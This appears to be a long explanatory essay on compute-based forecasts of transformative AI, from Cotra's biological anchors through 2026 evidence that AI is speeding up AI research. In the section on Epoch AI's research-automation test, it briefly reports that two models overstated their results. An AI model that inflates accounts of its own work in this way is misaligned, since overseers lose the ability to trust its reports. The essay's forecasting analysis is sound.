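Open Philanthropy assigned Cotra a larger project that used Carlsmith's estimate. Her 2020 draft report is more than 200 pages long, and Anson Ho summarises it in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022). Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

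She first estimated how much compute this would take with the algorithms of 2020. Since nobody knew, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
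| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after a million to a billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are much too low.

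The lifetime anchor starts by multiplying the number of seconds a 32-year-old has lived, about 10^9, by 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, both because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts and because a low figure would have implied that systems that already existed had a good chance of being transformative.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm. 10^41 FLOP spread across those animals over roughly 600 million years is about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal.

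The neural-network anchors take the brain's speed and ask how much data a network of that size would need. The seconds in the table are "subjective seconds", the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words. The effective horizon length is the amount of such experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. In predicting the next word it is about a second, while in learning to run a company it might be years. Then

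training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

A commenter on Cotra's later post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives her median for the last factor as 22 trillion. Multiplying this by 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of 30,000 seconds gives about 7 × 10^33 FLOP. The figure of 10^16 is ten times Carlsmith's central estimate, to allow for a less efficient design. The result is within a factor of five of Cotra's medium-horizon median, which comes from combining wide ranges instead of single values.

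### From compute to a year

The forecast date is the first year in which

spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ FLOP required with 2020 algorithms

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a cap that varied with the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

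The medium-horizon anchor shows how this produces a date. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and spending stops growing at $256 billion, roughly 1% of American GDP in the early 2020s. Suppose also that hardware starts from Cotra's 2020 value of 10^17 FLOP per dollar and that algorithms improve at a rate in the middle of her range.

| | 2025 | 2041 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
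| Spending on the run | $1 billion | $256 billion | $256 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^19 | 10^20 |
| Algorithmic gain since 2020 | 4× | 340× | 1,000× |
| Effective compute | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.9 × 10^33 | 2.7 × 10^34 |

Effective compute nearly reaches the required 3 × 10^34 in 2045. The same calculation gives 2027 for the lifetime anchor, 2037 for the short horizon, 2040 for the genome, 2056 for the long horizon and the mid-2070s for evolution. Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress would make the later dates even later. The dates span only about half a century, even though the anchors differ by a factor of 10 trillion, because the supply of compute grows exponentially.

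Cotra's full model used probability distributions for the training compute required. It gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### The 2022 update

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI to about 2040. She put the chance of it arriving at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036.

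The main reason was that she lowered her requirements for the model. She had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it might be enough to automate most AI research, since the resulting systems could then work out how to automate the rest. That task also seemed easier to learn with short horizons, because there is a great deal of code to learn from and running a program gives quick feedback. So she gave more weight to the possibility that a much larger GPT-3 would be enough.

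Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had surprised forecasters. Finally, she concluded that her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2020 had been almost ten times too low.

Cotra had assumed that the data a model needs grows as its parameter count to the power 0.8, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in proportion. A brain-sized model would therefore need more data, and so more compute, than she had thought. Some readers objected that a more efficient training method can't make a given level of performance harder to reach. That is true, but Cotra's method fixes the model's size rather than its performance, which makes sense only if brain size is a good guide to how large a model needs to be.

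The size of the human brain may overstate how large a network general AI needs. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that an animal can't easily double its training data, since it would have to live twice as long. Evolution may therefore have favoured large brains that learn from little data, while a developer with plenty of text could get the same ability from a smaller network.

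Cotra doesn't seem to have published another median since. In 2026, however, she wrote an essay titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works" (2021). He argued that a brain and a computer program use computation so differently that the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant, as the engine did for calculations about flight.

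Yudkowsky's other complaint was that such estimates always come out about 30 years ahead. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Bio Anchors* retells the imagined exchange in which he makes it. Open Philanthropy replies that its method would have pointed to around 2050 even if someone had applied it years earlier, and Yudkowsky answers that people will still be publishing 30-year estimates two years before the end. Open Philanthropy's reply is a good one if it is true, since a sound method should keep giving the same year, while a habit of saying "30 years" would keep moving it. Moravec's record doesn't fit that habit very well. His forecasts were 10 years ahead in 1976, about 20 by the end of that decade, 32 to 42 in 1988 and roughly 22 to 32 in 1998, and the last two pointed to about the same date.

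Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the report on narrower grounds. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms but valued the report for showing roughly how early or late transformative AI could plausibly be. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary of the method, argues that training runs will probably reach some of the report's more extreme milestones this century. If evolution, a wasteful process, could produce intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, engineers should be able to do so with the same amount.

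That argument assumes that the evolutionary anchor is an upper bound on the compute needed, which *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* disputes. The anchor counts only the computation done in nervous systems. But animals evolved in an environment the size of a planet, and a developer repeating the process would have to simulate one too. This hardly matters for an AI that learns from text, because the text already exists, but in that case the argument no longer rests on the comparison with evolution.

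Another criticism, made by the blogger Nostalgebraist, is that the model is less informative than it looks because it mostly restates the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. Any requirement becomes affordable eventually if prices fall for long enough. This is a fair description of the evolution anchor, but it fits the medium-horizon anchor less well, because in the worked example cheaper computing contributes a factor of 1,000 between 2020 and 2045, while spending rises more than 100,000-fold from the cost of GPT-3.

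Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the distribution was too narrow, even though it gives substantial probability to the 2030s and to dates after 2100. The model treats the rates of progress in prices and algorithms as single known values, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty about them. His changes to the model, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, produced an earlier date, and by December 2023 his median estimate was 2030 or earlier.

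### Which anchors had training runs passed by 2026?

The comparison depends on how fast algorithms have improved since 2020. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms improved 3× a year, training an equally capable model with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 1,000 times as much compute, or 10^30 FLOP. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10× a year, it would have taken 2 × 10^33 FLOP.

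| Anchor | FLOP | Physical compute | Effective compute at 3× a year | Effective compute at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, plain product | 10^24 | Passed in 2022 | Passed | Passed |
| Lifetime, Cotra's median | 10^28 | Not passed | Passed | Passed |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | Not passed | Not passed | Passed |
| Genome | 10^33 | Not passed | Not passed | Passed |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | Not passed | Not passed | Not passed |

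Training runs were far below the long-horizon and evolution anchors on all of these measures. Even at the rate of 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured with small models, effective compute would be just above Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor.

In 2022, PaLM's training compute passed the unadjusted estimate of the computation in a human lifetime. PaLM could answer exam questions and write short programs, but it couldn't do most of the intellectual work people do. So matching that estimate was not enough for general AI, at least with the methods of the time. McCarthy's old objection was right about this version of the claim, and Cotra was right to adjust the figure upwards.

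At 3× a year, Grok 4 was well past her adjusted median by July 2025. The best models of that summer had time horizons of a few hours on METR's software tasks, and GPT-6 Astra later finished some tasks that take a person a working week. These results don't settle whether such models are general AI, but they make an anchor that Cotra gave only 5% weight seem less far-fetched.

METR's time horizon is the length of tasks that a trained model can finish, while the horizon in Cotra's neural-network anchors is how much experience it takes to judge a change during training. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) treats the two as the same when it uses METR's results to rule out a horizon of seconds, on the grounds that models can already do most tasks of that length and aren't yet transformative. Pre-training gives feedback at every token, about once per subjective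 second. A reasoning model that writes 12,000 tokens before a program scores its answer has a horizon of around 45 minutes, just inside Cotra's medium range. Models trained in these ways now complete week-long tasks, which suggests that learning to do long tasks doesn't always require a long training horizon and supports Cotra's shift in 2022 towards shorter ones.

### How the growth assumptions turned out

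Cotra's projection of prices was reasonably good. It starts from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and implies 4 × 10^17 in 2025, compared with about 10^18 in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Her 2022 correction seems to have gone too far, because a starting point ten times higher would put the 2025 figure at 4 × 10^18.

She assumed that spending would grow rapidly before 2025 and 1.4× a year from then on. The cost of frontier runs had been growing 2.4× to 3.5× a year, but compute grew more slowly between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. After allowing for cheaper chips, this slower growth implies that spending on the largest run rose only about 1.2× to 1.3× a year. That is close to her assumption, but it depends on two uncertain estimates.

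The large error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her rate gives a sixfold gain by late 2026, while 3× a year gives about 1,000-fold. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, but assumed slower progress than they had found because she expected a transformative task to be broader and harder to optimise for. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

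Astral Codex Ten reports a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared these assumptions, and those of a 2023 successor model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. The two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year. It had grown 10.7× a year, the product of 3.6× from physical compute and 3.0× from algorithms. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gave 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was sound and that its result was wrong because one parameter was badly estimated. He also notes that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning, though Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late.

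The date for the medium-horizon anchor moves by a similar amount. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, effective compute reaches 3 × 10^34 in early 2031, rather than 2045, if physical compute grows 3.6× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year. The date would be 2027 if algorithms improved 10× a year from 2020 onward, and 2035 if they improved 1.57× a year. If growth in physical compute slowed to 1.49× a year from late 2028 while algorithms kept improving 3× a year, the date would be 2032. This last case assumes that algorithms can keep improving at that pace without much larger training runs, which is disputed.

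## What do newer forecasts based on compute predict?

Most of the newer forecasts predict that AI will take over AI research, or most intellectual work, between 2027 and the early 2030s. They start from things researchers can measure, such as prediction error or the length of tasks a model can finish, but forecasters still have to guess what level would be enough for AI to do this work. Forecasters also disagree about how heavily progress still depends on compute, now that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

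### Reading the requirement off a scaling law

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much training compute a model would need before an expert couldn't tell long stretches of its writing from a person's. This method is called the direct approach.

It relies on a second meaning of loss. The loss above the floor, L − E, is also the average evidence that each token gives a perfect judge about whether a machine wrote the text. The evidence adds up, so a judge who wants odds of 10 to 1 needs a total of ln 10, or 2.3. If people need s times as many tokens as a perfect judge, they can identify the machine after about

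k = 2.3 × s / (L − E)

tokens. A forecaster chooses a k long enough for valuable work, solves for the loss, and uses a scaling law to find the compute.

Epoch AI built an interactive forecast on this method in 2023. It based k on the length of a scientific paper, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and took its median for s, 53, from an internal poll. With k at 21,000 tokens, near the middle of the range on a log scale, the loss must fall to within 0.006 of the floor. That takes about 10^34 FLOP under Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which Epoch AI's model largely followed, but 6 × 10^31 FLOP under the corrected ones.

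Epoch AI then ran many simulations of trends in spending, chips and algorithms. Like Cotra, it looked for the first year in which effective compute exceeded the requirement. The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI said these weren't its authors' overall views. Another Epoch AI analysis, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, gave a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

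The method is meant to give an upper bound on the compute required, because imitating people is harder than matching their ability. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* points out that a model can be superhuman and still easy to tell apart from a person. Epoch AI therefore lowered its estimates of the requirement.

The weakest step is the extrapolation to such a small loss. The corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03, five times the gap the model would have to reach. The choice of constants also matters. If compute keeps growing 3.6× a year and algorithms keep improving 3× a year, effective compute passes the lower requirement in 2029 and the higher one in late 2031.

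### Models in which automation speeds itself up

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) makes growth in compute and algorithms depend on how much work AI can already do, whereas the direct approach treats that growth as given. Davidson assumed that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2022 algorithms, and that AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, would take a ten-thousandth as much. In the model, each task automated between those two levels adds AI labour to chip design and algorithm research. Effective compute then grows faster, which automates more tasks. Investors also spend more as AI becomes more useful.

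Without that feedback, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take about seven years at the 3.6× annual growth that Davidson expected, or four years at the measured 10.7×. With the feedback, his median for the whole transition was about three years. The weakest input is the 10^36 figure, which draws on Cotra's biological anchors, so the model still relies partly on a comparison with the brain. The 2043 date for full automation depends heavily on that figure.

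*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, extends the idea to the whole economy. In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute, and output is divided among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over time. In its simulations, economic growth speeds up severalfold well before AI can do every task, because workers move to the tasks that remain.

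GATE is more useful for exploring what would follow from automation than for predicting when it will happen, since the compute needed for full automation is again an input. The model also assumes that investors know what is coming, and they spend many times more on AI at the start than real companies did in 2025. This suggests either that real investors doubted the model's assumptions or that they couldn't raise and use the money so quickly.

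### Extending the time horizon

A simpler forecast extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, models would reach it in mid-2027.

Such forecasts have recently been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks, and by November the best models were finishing some week-long tasks.

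What would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so steady algorithmic progress requires research compute that keeps growing. In the long run this gives

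horizon growth = constant × compute growth

with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the horizon.

They tested part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. In both, the horizon rose with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes on logarithmic scales, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They also applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate would come seven years later than it otherwise would.

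A simplified example shows why higher reliability means a longer delay. Suppose the horizon starts at GPT-5's 3.6 hours in August 2025 and doubles every seven months, the long-run rate that Whitfill and colleagues used. At the start of 2028, growth in compute falls from 5× a year to 1.49×, the rate at which chips improve per dollar. The new doubling time is

7 months × ln 5 / ln 1.49 ≈ 28 months

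By then the 50% horizon is 62 hours, which is 1.4 doublings short of a working month. The 80% horizon is about an eighth as long, so it is three doublings further away.

| Month-long tasks | Doublings left in 2028 | Date if compute growth continues | Date if it slows | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 1.4 | Late 2028 | Mid-2031 | 2.5 years |
| 80% success | 4.4 | Mid-2030 | Spring 2038 | 7.7 years |

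Every doubling still to come takes 21 months longer, so milestones that are further off suffer more.

The formula fits progress since 2024 poorly, because the horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four although training compute didn't grow any faster. If the faster pace holds, models will complete month-long tasks before a slowdown in 2028 can delay that milestone. Whitfill and colleagues are open about their key assumption that compute limits research, which leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could keep improving algorithms without more compute.

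### The AI Futures Project's models

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. The group's simulation model first predicts when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

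The model originally used METR's time horizon to set the effective compute required. But nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether each doubling gets easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing only the parameter for the second question could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters instead of 33.

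Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log2((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates give a wait of 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

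The present uplift is uncertain. A METR experiment with software developers found 1.04× to 1.2×, while Anthropic's employees reported 4× in an April survey. METR (2026) considers its figure a probable lower bound, because developers who expected the most from AI were less willing to take part or to submit the tasks it would help with most. Starting from 1.2× would move the date to May 2029, while starting from 4×, with the 3.5-month doubling time that the surveys suggest, would move it to May 2027.

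When the group combined its methods, the median forecasts were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In most of these models, AI research speeds up once AI can do enough of it. METR concluded in November 2026 that this had already begun at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

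The main public evidence of acceleration is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the index rose only 1.4 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

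Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose compute and algorithms each supply half of the growth in effective compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

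In an August document, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning level. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed.

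The other figures measure quite different things.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress at Anthropic (AECI) | 1.9 times as fast | Covers well-specified tasks only |
| Code produced at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much | Writing code is only part of research |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own uplift, autumn 2026 | about 12× | Informal self-reports |
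| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings |
| Share of a human training method's gain that models achieved | 15% and 2% | One method and two models |

An eightfold increase in code could mean a much smaller gain in research. Kwa, a METR researcher, assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. Under the standard economic formula in his note, eight times as much code then multiplies total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate requires the extra code to be as useful as the old code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If the bottleneck is finding good ideas, a company may use the extra code to test more bad ideas.

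The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch let models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

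Epoch AI's result doesn't contradict METR's estimate. A model that can't invent an important method may still save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Epoch AI's result is better evidence against the idea that human researchers had become unnecessary by autumn 2026.

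Reasoning models could also explain some of the acceleration. Nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI also links the general acceleration since 2024 to reasoning models, and the smaller speed-up across all developers fits this explanation. However, METR had more evidence than AECI, and the public report doesn't show whether that evidence rules this explanation out.

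Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI helped but thinks research compute deserves much of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy them more computing for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share of the acceleration then falls from METR's 80% to about 44%. On this view, compute still matters a great deal, but the relevant measure is a lab's total research compute, which can rise quickly even while its largest training run hardly grows.

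### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

All of the group's forecasters now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Simple extrapolations of research skill, staff uplift and automation levels gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched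 METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

That last date deserves the least weight. It comes from a model whose predictions had just proved badly wrong, and the forecasters couldn't confidently explain why. The extrapolations are somewhat better evidence, but most of them rely on about a year of data from a single company.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The compounding depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and whether experiments run short of compute. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

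### Has general AI already arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era". The company said the model probably marked the onset of AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

At launch, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and could operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. It also scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles meant to test whether a system can learn something new. But OpenAI ran Astra with its own supporting software, and comparison models may have used different set-ups. Nvidia had already scored 100% on the public puzzles in August with an elaborate system built around a model, so the score depends partly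 on the system around the model.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder, François Chollet, had proposed in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A high score on one benchmark can't establish that, since someone may still design a harder one.

OpenAI's charter sets a standard of useful work. Epoch AI tested this more directly in November 2026 by giving six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard for an employee. By the staff's grading, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

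One research group's work is a tiny sample of the economy, and a model can be worth using at 82% of an employee's standard if it costs much less. But the charter requires AI to outperform people at most valuable work, and much of that work is physical, so the published evidence doesn't support Brockman's announcement by that definition. He has a reasonable case under a looser definition, such as a system that can attempt almost any task on a computer and does many of them better than most people.

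Forecasts for AGI are hard to compare for the same reason. An Automated Coder could exist while the best human researchers still chose which experiments to run, and a Superhuman AI Researcher might not be able to do the work of a hospital's staff.

### Why the dates moved

| Forecast | Milestone | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2050 | about 2040 |
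| Davidson's model, 2023 to 2025 | Full automation | 2043 | 2030 |
| Lifland, early to April 2026 | Automated Coder | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, early to April 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August to November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | 2027 |

Cheaper computing explains part of Cotra's ten-year shift. Her corrected estimate of FLOP per dollar would move the medium-horizon date in the earlier worked example from 2045 to 2041. Most of the rest of the shift came from her choosing an easier target.

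Davidson's date moved because effective compute had grown faster than he expected. Assuming he expected algorithms to improve at Cotra's rate of about 1.3× a year, faster growth in physical compute accounts for a quarter of the difference between actual and expected growth on a logarithmic scale, and faster improvement in algorithms accounts for the rest.

The changes in April 2026 had even less to do with compute. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes them mainly to faster growth in the time horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. METR's report was the largest influence on the November change, and it rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If Tadepalli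 is right, though, about half of the November change came from compute for experiments.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, which would delay the scenario's later stages unless AI sped up research enough to compensate.
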